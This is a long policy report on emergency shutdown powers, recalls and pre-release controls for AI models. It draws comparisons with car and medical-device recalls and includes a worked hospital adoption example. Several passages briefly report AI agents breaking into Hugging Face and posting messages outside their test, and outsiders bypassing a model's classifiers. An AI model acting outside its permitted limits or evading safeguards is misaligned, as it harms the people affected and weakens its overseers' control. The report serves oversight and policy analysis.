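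The agency's recommendations appeared on 18 November. They include state safety standards for all AI developers, independent testing, and authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could use the shutdown power when a company refuses to contain a system itself, and companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

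None of this binds companies yet. Legislators can propose new bills from 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". The independent organisations that would check the switches don't officially exist yet either, since the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria they must meet.

### Foreign companies and downloaded copies

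An authority has the most power over companies with staff, servers or income in its territory, but the effects can extend abroad. In the June suspension, a US order removed Fable 5 from customers in Europe, and European authorities had no part in the decision and no way to reverse it. In September 2026, the UK government rejected calls for its own kill switch. The title of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, comes from the argument that a country that restrains its own AI remains exposed to systems created in the United States.

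The EU can still influence American developers because they want European customers. A provider that values the European market less can leave, which protects Europeans from the hosted service but does not correct the model. When Italy's data-protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's published weights and run them without sending the company any data.

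A recall order to the provider would not affect those downloaded copies either. The authority could order a hospital to stop using its copy, but would first have to find out that the hospital had one.

### What happened when Italy restricted ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy.

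The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the restriction's effects in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that bypass internet blocks rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The economists concluded that many people had quickly found a way around the restriction.

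The study did not observe anyone using ChatGPT, so its evidence that people got around the ban is indirect. Some programmers may have restored their output by returning to their old methods or switching to another tool. Programmers are also better than most people at getting around a block, so the result probably exaggerates how easily the general public did so. The size of the initial fall is uncertain too. When the same economists studied a larger group, of more than 36,000 GitHub users, they found that the ban briefly increased the output of less experienced programmers and reduced that of experienced ones on routine tasks. The safest conclusion is that some people, especially skilled users, will get around a national block within days, which would be a serious weakness if the block were meant to stop a capable attacker.

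The restriction served the authority's purpose fairly well. OpenAI added clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. Even though some users could get around the block, the order gave OpenAI, a foreign company, a reason to negotiate because it still wanted to serve Italy openly.

### When the evidence arrives slowly

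Authorities tend to act after receiving a report, so the reporting deadline adds to the detection lag. If the hosted chatbot from the clinic example gives 50 dangerous answers a day across 1,000 clinics, it will give another 750 while the developer waits the full 15 days to report, or another 100 under a 48-hour deadline. A responsible developer would correct the fault before reporting it, but legal powers exist partly to deal with developers that don't.

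A shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI disclosed it a day after connecting it to its own agents. It might have helped with the earlier messages on DSEwiki, which OpenAI had very probably noticed by 21 June. With a 15-day legal deadline, officials would have had a report by 6 July, five days before agents began to break into Hugging Face, and a 48-hour limit would have moved that up to 23 June. They might have done nothing with the report, since messages on an obscure website looked harmless, but they could at least have asked what OpenAI's other agents were doing.

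Deadlines don't help if nobody recognises an incident. Suppose the chatbot's wrong doses contribute to the deaths of 12 children at 12 clinics over a year, which passes the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of ten deaths. Each child was already seriously ill, each clinic knows about only one death, and a doctor approved every dose. By the time a researcher links the deaths to the chatbot, the developer may have replaced the model twice. Emergency powers are designed for sudden disasters with an obvious source, so they would do little for these patients.

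### The dispute over emergency authority

Public concern explains some of the pressure for new powers. Frazier and Lisa Klaassen, writing in Lawfare, cite a Politico poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. But they object that the proposals are vague. Making them precise means weighing speed against the risk of mistakes.

Supporters of government authority argue that a company should not be the only judge of whether its product is too dangerous to run. The company loses money if it shuts the product down, while other people bear much of the harm if it waits. OpenAI's decision to let its test continue after the alarm of 27 June supports this argument, because an official would not have been worried about delaying OpenAI's research. The official still might not have decided better, since OpenAI's staff knew far more about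 the test.

Opponents fear that officials will use the power for other ends. They can cite several events from Anthropic's year, though the courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had treated the company unlawfully. When the June order arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. By contrast, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix a grave weakness or withdraw the model, and acted only after it refused. The public still cannot tell which account is closer to the truth because the government never published its evidence.

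In an essay published days before the June order, Dario Amodei proposed that any decision to block a model be based on third-party assessments, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". But Rif Saurous of METR told California's Senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. The state's advisers therefore suggest that officials, rather than companies, might choose which auditor assesses each company.

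How much proof officials should require before suspending a model depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Suppose they suspect that a model is helping attackers. Suspending it for five days would cost its customers $100 million, and would prevent $1 billion in damage if the suspicion is correct. On these invented figures, a suspension is worthwhile if the suspicion has more than a 10 per cent chance of being correct. Officials who acted at exactly 10 per cent would be wrong nine times out of ten, and each time they would disrupt the hospitals and businesses that use the model. If the suspension would prevent only $150 million in damage, they would need to be at least 67 per cent sure.

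The AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident to have happened, which prevents most false alarms but also gives up most chances to act early. A vague standard such as "an emergency" makes false alarms more likely. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the recent California and federal proposals assume that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe, and asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and argues that the switch itself would bring about disaster. That is too strong as a general claim, since the large hosts can already switch their models off. But a central switch would attract attackers, and a false order could do more damage as more hospitals and power companies depend on a model.

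Courts can correct a mistaken order, but they rarely do so quickly. The appeals court in Washington left the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in force for more than five months before ruling on it. The same court would hear challenges under the AI Kill Switch Act. A company that lost its main product for five months because of a mistaken order might not recover, even if it won in court.

Emergency orders could instead expire after a few days unless the government persuaded a judge to extend them. Officials could then act on modest evidence when delay is dangerous, but would need much better evidence to keep a model offline. A judge could hear secret evidence in private, but this would make it harder for the company to respond. Congress would have to decide what officials must prove at each stage, and Rozenshtein argues that it should write such standards if the government intends to switch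 models on and off. The June order had no deadline of this kind and lasted 18 days without a judge examining the evidence.

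## What do recalls of cars and medical devices show?

Governments have hardly ever ordered a company to withdraw an AI model, so there is little direct evidence of how well such orders work. Makers of cars and medical devices have carried out thousands of recalls, and some of the products involved now run on AI. Records of these recalls help to show both whether a remedy reaches the products in use and whether it removes the hazard.

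### How many recalled cars get the remedy

In the United States, a car maker that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), write to the owners and offer a free remedy. It then reports how many cars it has remedied, every quarter for two years and annually for three more. According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), 62.1 per cent of the cars that major makers recalled between 2018 and 2022 had received the remedy by the fifth quarterly report, compared with 61 per cent for 2010 to 2022. Both figures exclude cars that had been scrapped, exported or stolen.

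Newer cars are more likely to get the remedy. When the oldest car in a recall was no more than three years old, 84 per cent got it. New cars tend to go back to the dealer for servicing, while older ones change hands and the maker loses touch with the owner. Delay also seems to reduce the share of cars remedied. Makers that had a remedy ready within 60 days got it to about 80 per cent of cars, and those that took a year got it to about 50 per cent. Some of that difference may come from the enormous recalls of Takata air bags, which involved old cars and a shortage of parts.

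NHTSA officials told GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, that a growing number of recalls need no workshop visit. The maker updates the car's software wirelessly instead. NHTSA's averages include both wireless updates and workshop repairs, so the rate for workshop repairs alone is probably a little below 62 per cent.

Tesla's recalls can be compared more closely because the maker is the same. The table's figures come from the fifth quarterly report on each recall, all published by NHTSA: *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) for the driver-assistance system Autopilot, *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) for the bonnet, *Recall Quarterly Report 24V457* (2026) for the trim and *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026) for the air bag.

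| Defect | Remedy | Cars recalled | Remedied by the fifth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's controls may not prevent misuse | Software | 2,031,220 | 98.4% |
| Car may not detect an unlatched bonnet | Software | 1,849,638 | 98.9% |
| Trim may come off | Physical repair | 12,150 | 84.4% |
| Air bag may tear | Physical repair | 487 | 69.8% |

The software recalls also moved much faster. About seven weeks after Tesla began writing to owners about Autopilot, 90 per cent of the cars had the new software. The two physical repairs had been done on 20 and 25 per cent of cars after five or six weeks.

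NHTSA warns against comparing completion rates across recalls because the age of the cars and the supply of parts differ. The air-bag recall is also tiny. But the gap in speed is too large for those differences to explain much of it. Even so, nearly 24,000 cars still lacked the Autopilot update at the end of 2025, two years after the recall.

### Whether Tesla's Autopilot update worked

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, investigated it for more than two years and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. In December 2023 Tesla recalled every US car with the system. The software update was meant to make drivers pay attention and stop them from using Autopilot where it was not designed to work.

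In April 2024 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. It also cites Tesla as saying that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could easily reverse it. So a car can count as remedied in the quarterly reports while part of the remedy is switched off.

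Twenty crashes among two million cars in about four months do not prove that the update failed, because no update would prevent every crash. A proper test would compare crashes per mile driven on Autopilot before and after the update. NHTSA's trials are more direct evidence. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when investigators covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and updated software in when the warnings began. Phil Koopman, an expert on automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. The trials do not quite establish that, because a covered camera is only one condition, though a careless driver can create it with a piece of tape.

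RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations* still listed the inquiry as open in April 2026, two years after it began. By then the update had reached almost 99 per cent of the cars, but the public still had no official finding on whether it made them safer.

Other software remedies have ended better. In June 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into Teslas that lost their power steering, as Quartz (2026) reported. Tesla had sent a remote fix to about 376,000 cars. The fault had a specific technical cause, which involved voltage irregularities and stress on circuit boards. Autopilot is harder to correct because its danger depends on how drivers behave, and chatbots are more like Autopilot in this respect.

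### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, is a cleaner test of whether software remedies work because it owns all its cars and doesn't need to find owners or persuade drivers to keep a safeguard on.

In November 2025 Waymo updated its software because its cars had sometimes driven past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* records that the update reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November, before Waymo filed the recall. In January 2026 Waymo's cars were involved in further incidents with school buses in Austin, Texas, including one with a bus on a special-needs route, which the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining. Ten months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo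 vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That may partly reflect more driving and closer scrutiny, so the update may still have helped, but it did not remove the hazard.

The problem with closed freeway lanes has a similar history. In April and May 2026, at least 13 Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco area. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that the company began installing new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, give those zones more weight relative to other hazards and slow down.

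Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo changed its software again on 6 November to keep cars away from such lanes, but that three days later three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. The next day another car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, calling the cars' repeated entry into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

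On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls covering its entire fleet of 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision, and Waymo had finished the update to fix the problem on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo did not yet have a fix. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that the closed-lane incidents had caused no reported collisions or injuries.

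A recall without a fix can still protect people if the company can switch off the dangerous function. Waymo's cars cannot enter a closed freeway lane if they stay off freeways. In the spring, when its cars risked driving into floodwater on faster roads, the company limited their use in bad weather and updated their maps. NHTSA recorded that these restrictions had reached every affected car by 20 April, while the full remedy was still in development. A host could stop a chatbot from answering questions about children's doses while engineers work on the error. But the restriction has to match the hazard, and it is much easier to tell whether a car is on a freeway than whether a vaguely worded question is about a dose.

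Overall, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Its analysis, which Fortune reported in November, covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. For serious crashes, Rivers gives the company's figure as 95 per cent fewer. Cars with a low overall crash rate can still have a dangerous fault in a rare situation, and road workers have good reason to care about the fault. But if Waymo had withdrawn every car, many passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, and more of them might have been hurt. Restricting only freeway driving avoided most of that risk.

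### Recalls of medical devices that use AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared 1,357 medical devices that use AI, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. About three-quarters are for radiology. Most devices reach the market through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not have to test it on patients first.

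In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues checked 950 AI-enabled devices against the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3 per cent), in 182 recall events. A fault that affected several devices could count as several events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the events.

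Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43 per cent) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k). Of the AI devices themselves, only 3.4 per cent had a recall in their first year. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with validated devices, after the researchers adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Clinical validation here includes tests on existing patient data as well as trials that follow new patients. Among the 60 recalled devices, those without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls, compared with about 2 for those with it.

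*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study of largely the same devices, found a weaker link. Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent for those with one, but the difference shrank once the researchers took other features into account. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated that the chance of recall within a year was 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Their model also adjusted for problems that users reported after sale. If poor testing leads to such problems, which then lead to recalls, this adjustment could hide part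 of its effect.

Neither study can establish that testing before sale prevents recalls. A company that pays for a clinical study may also write better software and train users more carefully. The kind of product also matters a great deal, since devices that combined software with hardware were far more likely to be recalled than software alone in the later study. Randomly assigning companies to test or skip testing would separate these explanations, but nobody does this.

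Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices in the first study but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls, perhaps because their devices were more widely used and people had more chances to notice faults. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may be responsible, but their study cannot separate that effect from heavier use. It also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so it would miss faults that companies corrected this way.

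### What makes these recalls possible

A carmaker knows how many cars it built and usually who bought them, and the law makes it responsible for the remedy. Every car also has an identification number, which owners can enter on NHTSA's website to check for recalls. Medical-device makers must report certain adverse events to the FDA, and European rules require them to publish safety notices when they take corrective action. Regulators also have staff to follow up. NHTSA processed 1,000 new recalls in 2023, covering more than 39 million vehicles and pieces of equipment, while continuing to supervise recalls from earlier years.

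| Condition | Hosted model | Copy installed by a customer | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered products | The host can list the versions it runs | The supplier may know its customers but not how many copies each one made | Nobody has a list of copies |
| Known owners | The host knows its account holders, but often not the people who use other companies' products built on the model | The contract names the customer | Many users are anonymous |
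| Responsible maker | The host can make the correction itself | The supplier writes the correction and the customer installs it | Whoever altered the model may be unknown or unwilling to help |
| Mandatory reports | Some laws require reports of serious incidents | The supplier can report only what customers tell it | Usually nobody sees enough to report |
| Regulator with staff | The EU has one with power to order a recall; the United States does not | A regulator can order a known customer to stop | A regulator can act only against the sites and users it finds |

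These conditions don't guarantee good information even for cars. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator learned about Waymo and school buses from a news report of one incident, even though Waymo owned every car involved. NHTSA (2025) also found that Tesla had filed numerous crash reports months late, when the rules required most of them within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The completion rates may also be unreliable, because NHTSA cannot verify the numbers that makers send it.

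Hosted models are most like Waymo's cars, since one company controls every unit and can change them all. Low completion rates for workshop repairs are therefore a minor concern, and the repeated failures of Waymo's remedies are much more relevant. The company does have to know where every copy is, and OpenAI took ten days to stop the last reported copy of its research model running on its own computers.

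Copies of a model that customers install are more like cars that need a workshop visit. A clinic with good technical staff might install corrections more reliably than a typical car owner books a repair. But a new version of a model can break the clinic's other software, while a free car repair rarely stops anything else from working.

The comparison with car and medical device recalls doesn't hold for open-weight models. A recall's completion rate is the number of products remedied divided by the number recalled, and it can't be calculated for a published model because nobody knows how many copies exist. A car maker can also stop building faulty cars, but people can keep copying a faulty model after it is recalled.

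General-purpose models also lack a defined use against which a regulator can judge defects. A device cleared to detect strokes is defective if it misses too many strokes. But a chatbot that wasn't sold for calculating drug doses has no official standard of dosing accuracy, even if thousands of doctors use it for that.

A regulator that supervised AI recalls would need to measure how far a correction spread and how well it worked. Suppose that each of the 1,000 clinics runs its own copy of the chatbot, and that together the copies give 50 dangerous answers a day. A correction that removes the fault but reaches only 62 per cent of the clinics leaves 19 dangerous answers a day. One that reaches every clinic but only halves the error rate leaves 25, even though its completion rate is 100 per cent.

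## What can controls applied before release or adoption achieve?

A correction that reaches only 62 per cent of clinics is a smaller problem if most faults never reach the clinics. People can catch a fault early when a developer decides whether to release a model, and again when an organisation decides whether to adopt it. The developer still holds every copy before release. An organisation that hasn't yet adopted the model still has its old procedures, and nobody's work there depends on it.

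### Testing against a threshold

Many developers test a new model for a few dangerous abilities and commit in advance to stronger safeguards if the model reaches a set level of ability. For biological weapons, a company might set this level at significant help to someone with an ordinary science education. It then writes tasks that measure such help and gives them to the model. The result determines which safeguards the model needs, or whether the company can release it.

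Companies have acted on results well short of proof. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes several examples. Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

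A test can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model may fail only because the testers worded the task badly or gave the model no tools. Testers of an open-weight model should also train it further on harmful material, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because some users will do the same.

The developer usually sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, and it loses money if it has to hold the model back. Outside evaluators reduce this conflict of interest if they have enough access. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Even a test run honestly covers only the dangers that someone thought to name. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

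### Withholding a model

If a model is too capable for its safeguards, the developer can withhold it until the safeguards improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) disclosed in late November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, those with leading-edge abilities, because it had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause will last until the classifiers improve, and it has delayed some launches.

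Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). CyberScoop confuses this separate decision with the release pause, but the six weeks are not the length of that pause.

With Fable 5, Anthropic trained a better classifier only after outsiders had bypassed the old ones and the government had forced the model offline. The pause reverses that order and is much easier on customers, because nobody has built anything on an unreleased model.

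Withholding a model doesn't restrict models that are already public or that belong to other companies. Amodei writes that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a competitor could soon offer something similar with weaker filters. Anthropic also sets its own standard and decides when the classifiers meet it. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the pause ended because the classifiers had improved or because a competitor had got ahead. Amodei favours legislation, and has suggested that a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted.

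### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives access to a few users first and widens it as evidence accumulates. Suppose again that the dosing chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one question in a hundred and that people take 30 days to notice. If the developer releases it to 1,000 clinics at once, the chatbot gives 1,500 dangerous answers in that time, compared with 15 if the developer starts with ten clinics.

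But the ten clinics ask only 1,500 questions in total. A fault that affects one answer in 10,000 has about a 14 per cent chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.9999^1500), and someone would still have to recognise it. A staged release therefore limits the damage from common faults much better than it reveals rare ones. The first users also need to resemble the later ones, because results from ten teaching hospitals with specialist pharmacists would reveal little about how the system would perform in a village clinic.

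The first stage can take place inside the company, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running before any release. Amodei says Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Lotz reports that, as an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Two weeks allows a good deal of testing but is too short to reveal problems that develop slowly.

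A developer cannot publish a model's weights in stages, because the first person to download them can pass them on, but it can host the model for a while before publishing them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, made its Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its own apps on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. During that gap it could still have withdrawn the model, although there is no sign that it planned the gap for that purpose.

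### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Users can remove a model's refusals and keep its knowledge, but they can recover much less about a subject from a model that was never trained on text about it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters each, from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. They removed documents about biological threats from some of the training sets.

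The strictest version of the filter deleted every document that contained at least two keywords from a list, which was about 8 per cent of the main training set. For the last part of the training data, a milder version also used a classifier to check the flagged documents and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology. Experts had written the questions as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. A model could have scored 46 per cent by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also used a harder format in which a model could not compare the answers. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their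 general knowledge did not appear to decline.

It was also hard to teach the filtered models the missing material. After up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, they still did much worse than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal handling of harmful subjects. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove a weak safeguard without meaning to.

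The longest attack took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so a determined group could run a much longer one. The result shows that filtering makes misuse harder, but not that it makes misuse impossible.

Filtering failed when someone gave the model the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking helped against this, and models with both protections did best overall, but nothing the researchers tried withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. They point out that anyone who can find the passage could read it without a model. That is reassuring about single facts, but less so about an agent that can search the web, collect fifty papers and combine them into a plan.

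#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied a similar method to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made it by giving its earlier model, K3, a great deal of further training. During that training the model became steadily better at hacking, although nobody had set out to teach it. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises among its practice tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

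Moonshot then measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the working program, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose. The table combines scores from Maier with others from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

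| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the filtering | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Further training without filtering raised the score by 57 percentage points, and filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The released model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one, but it still solves four out of five tasks. The scores also don't measure how quickly someone could restore the lost ability by training the model on hacking material.

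The effect was probably smaller than in *Deep Ignorance* for two reasons. Moonshot filtered only the data for later training, after K3 had learned from its original data. Hacking also depends heavily on programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A model that understands a program's source code can often work out how to break it, but it cannot work out the results of a laboratory experiment it has never read about. Filtering is therefore more promising for keeping dangerous facts from a model than for preventing dangerous uses of a general skill.

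*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own measure it met this aim, since DeepSeek's model scored higher and closed models scored higher still. But a comparison of raw ability doesn't account for the control that is lost when weights are published. Moonshot also argues that open models help people secure old software that hardly anyone reviews. Maier suggests that other developers could report the same comparison, with and without filtering. This would be useful because a single score for a released model doesn't show what its safeguards achieved.

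### How a hospital could decide whether to adopt a chatbot

Few organisations can influence how a developer trains a model, but any organisation can decide whether to use it. Suppose a hospital is considering a hosted chatbot to suggest antibiotic doses. The numbers in this example are invented.

The hospital starts by defining how the chatbot will be used. Its pharmacists will ask about antibiotic doses for patients with reduced kidney function, and the chatbot will read laboratory results but not write prescriptions. A narrow definition makes testing possible, because nobody could assemble a fair set of test cases for a use as broad as "help with medicines".

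The hospital then decides which outcomes it will not accept, before anyone has seen a result. It counts a dose as dangerous if it is more than twice the correct dose, or half or less. It will refuse the product unless tests give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one answer in a hundred is dangerous. If it set the limit afterwards, a manager who had spent months on the purchase might accept whatever the chatbot had achieved.

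Two pharmacists take 300 past cases from the hospital's records, remove the patients' names and agree on the correct dose for each. The vendor's published scores can't replace this test, because they come from other patients and perhaps other guidelines. The pharmacists give the system each case three times, since its answers vary, and count the worst answer. The system gives a dangerous dose in six cases, all among the 40 that involve children under two.

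The hospital could exclude those children from the proposed use. It should not count the other 260 cases as a passed test, because it chose the exclusion after seeing where the errors were. The pharmacists therefore test 300 new cases from the remaining patients and find no dangerous dose. A chatbot that gave a dangerous dose in 1 per cent of cases would have about a 5 per cent chance of giving none in 300 (0.99^300), so the product just meets the limit.

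If each pharmacist spends ten minutes on a case, the 600 cases take 200 hours of work. A small clinic could not spare that time, but it could share the work with similar clinics or wait until someone it trusts has done it.

The hospital then tests the chatbot on one ward for four weeks. The pharmacists calculate every dose before they see the chatbot's answer, so no patient depends on it. The trial adds about 400 comparisons, but it is more useful for finding problems that past cases cannot reveal, such as laboratory results that arrive in the wrong units, or staff who ask about drugs outside the approved use. The hospital also checks whether the chatbot saves time or prevents errors, because if it does neither, there is no reason to accept the risk.

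The hospital tests its controls during the trial. Someone switches off the chatbot during a night shift and checks whether staff go back to the drug reference. A manager picks an answer from two weeks earlier and asks the vendor for the model version, instructions and laboratory values used to produce it. If the vendor cannot supply them, the hospital should resolve this in the contract before signing.

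The hospital also writes down what would make it stop, and names a person with the authority to act.

| Event | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| A dangerous dose reaches a patient | Suspends the chatbot the same day and investigates |
| The score on the weekly set of 200 questions falls to 171 or lower | Repeats the test, and suspends the chatbot if the result is the same |
| The vendor changes the model or adds a feature without notice | Returns to trial conditions until the pharmacists have tested it again |
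| Pharmacists miss too many of the wrong doses planted to test them | Requires an independent calculation for every dose |
| Twelve months pass | Lets the approval lapse unless someone makes the case for renewing it |

An expiry date is useful because, without one, a product can stay in use without anyone deciding to keep it. The hospital finally approves the chatbot only for adults and children aged two and over. It was still free to refuse the chatbot altogether because it had not yet signed a long contract or cancelled its drug reference.

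### Federal rules and advance approval of changes

US federal agencies have to follow a similar procedure for their riskier uses of AI. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. M-25-21 sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs would normally have to treat a dosing chatbot as high-impact, while a private hospital would not.

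For a high-impact use, M-25-21 requires the agency to test the system under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects before use. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and give those affected a way to appeal. An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model may test it by querying it and studying the answers. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop any high-impact use that falls short. M-25-22 adds requirements for contracts, including protection against dependence on one vendor.

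The duty to stop makes these rules stronger than most policies on AI. But each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for instance if it would seriously impede critical operations, and small pilots can be exempt. Each agency also judges its own compliance, so a department that badly wants a system decides whether that system meets the requirements.

An approval also applies to the product as it was when it was tested. The FDA partly addresses this for medical devices that use AI. Under a 2022 law, a maker can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe each change, explain how the maker will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

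A company that sells software for detecting strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new types of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many strokes as the old one on a fixed set of scans. A version that failed could not be released under the plan, and software for detecting tumours would need a new application. Such a plan lets patients benefit from improvements sooner without changing the standard the FDA agreed to. However, the FDA has to trust the company to run the tests properly.

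The approach suits products with a narrow purpose, but a chatbot's developer may change thousands of behaviours in one update and cannot list them all in advance. The hospital could still apply the idea by agreeing with its vendor that an update will reach the pharmacists only after it passes the hospital's own test of dosing questions.

### What tests and trials miss

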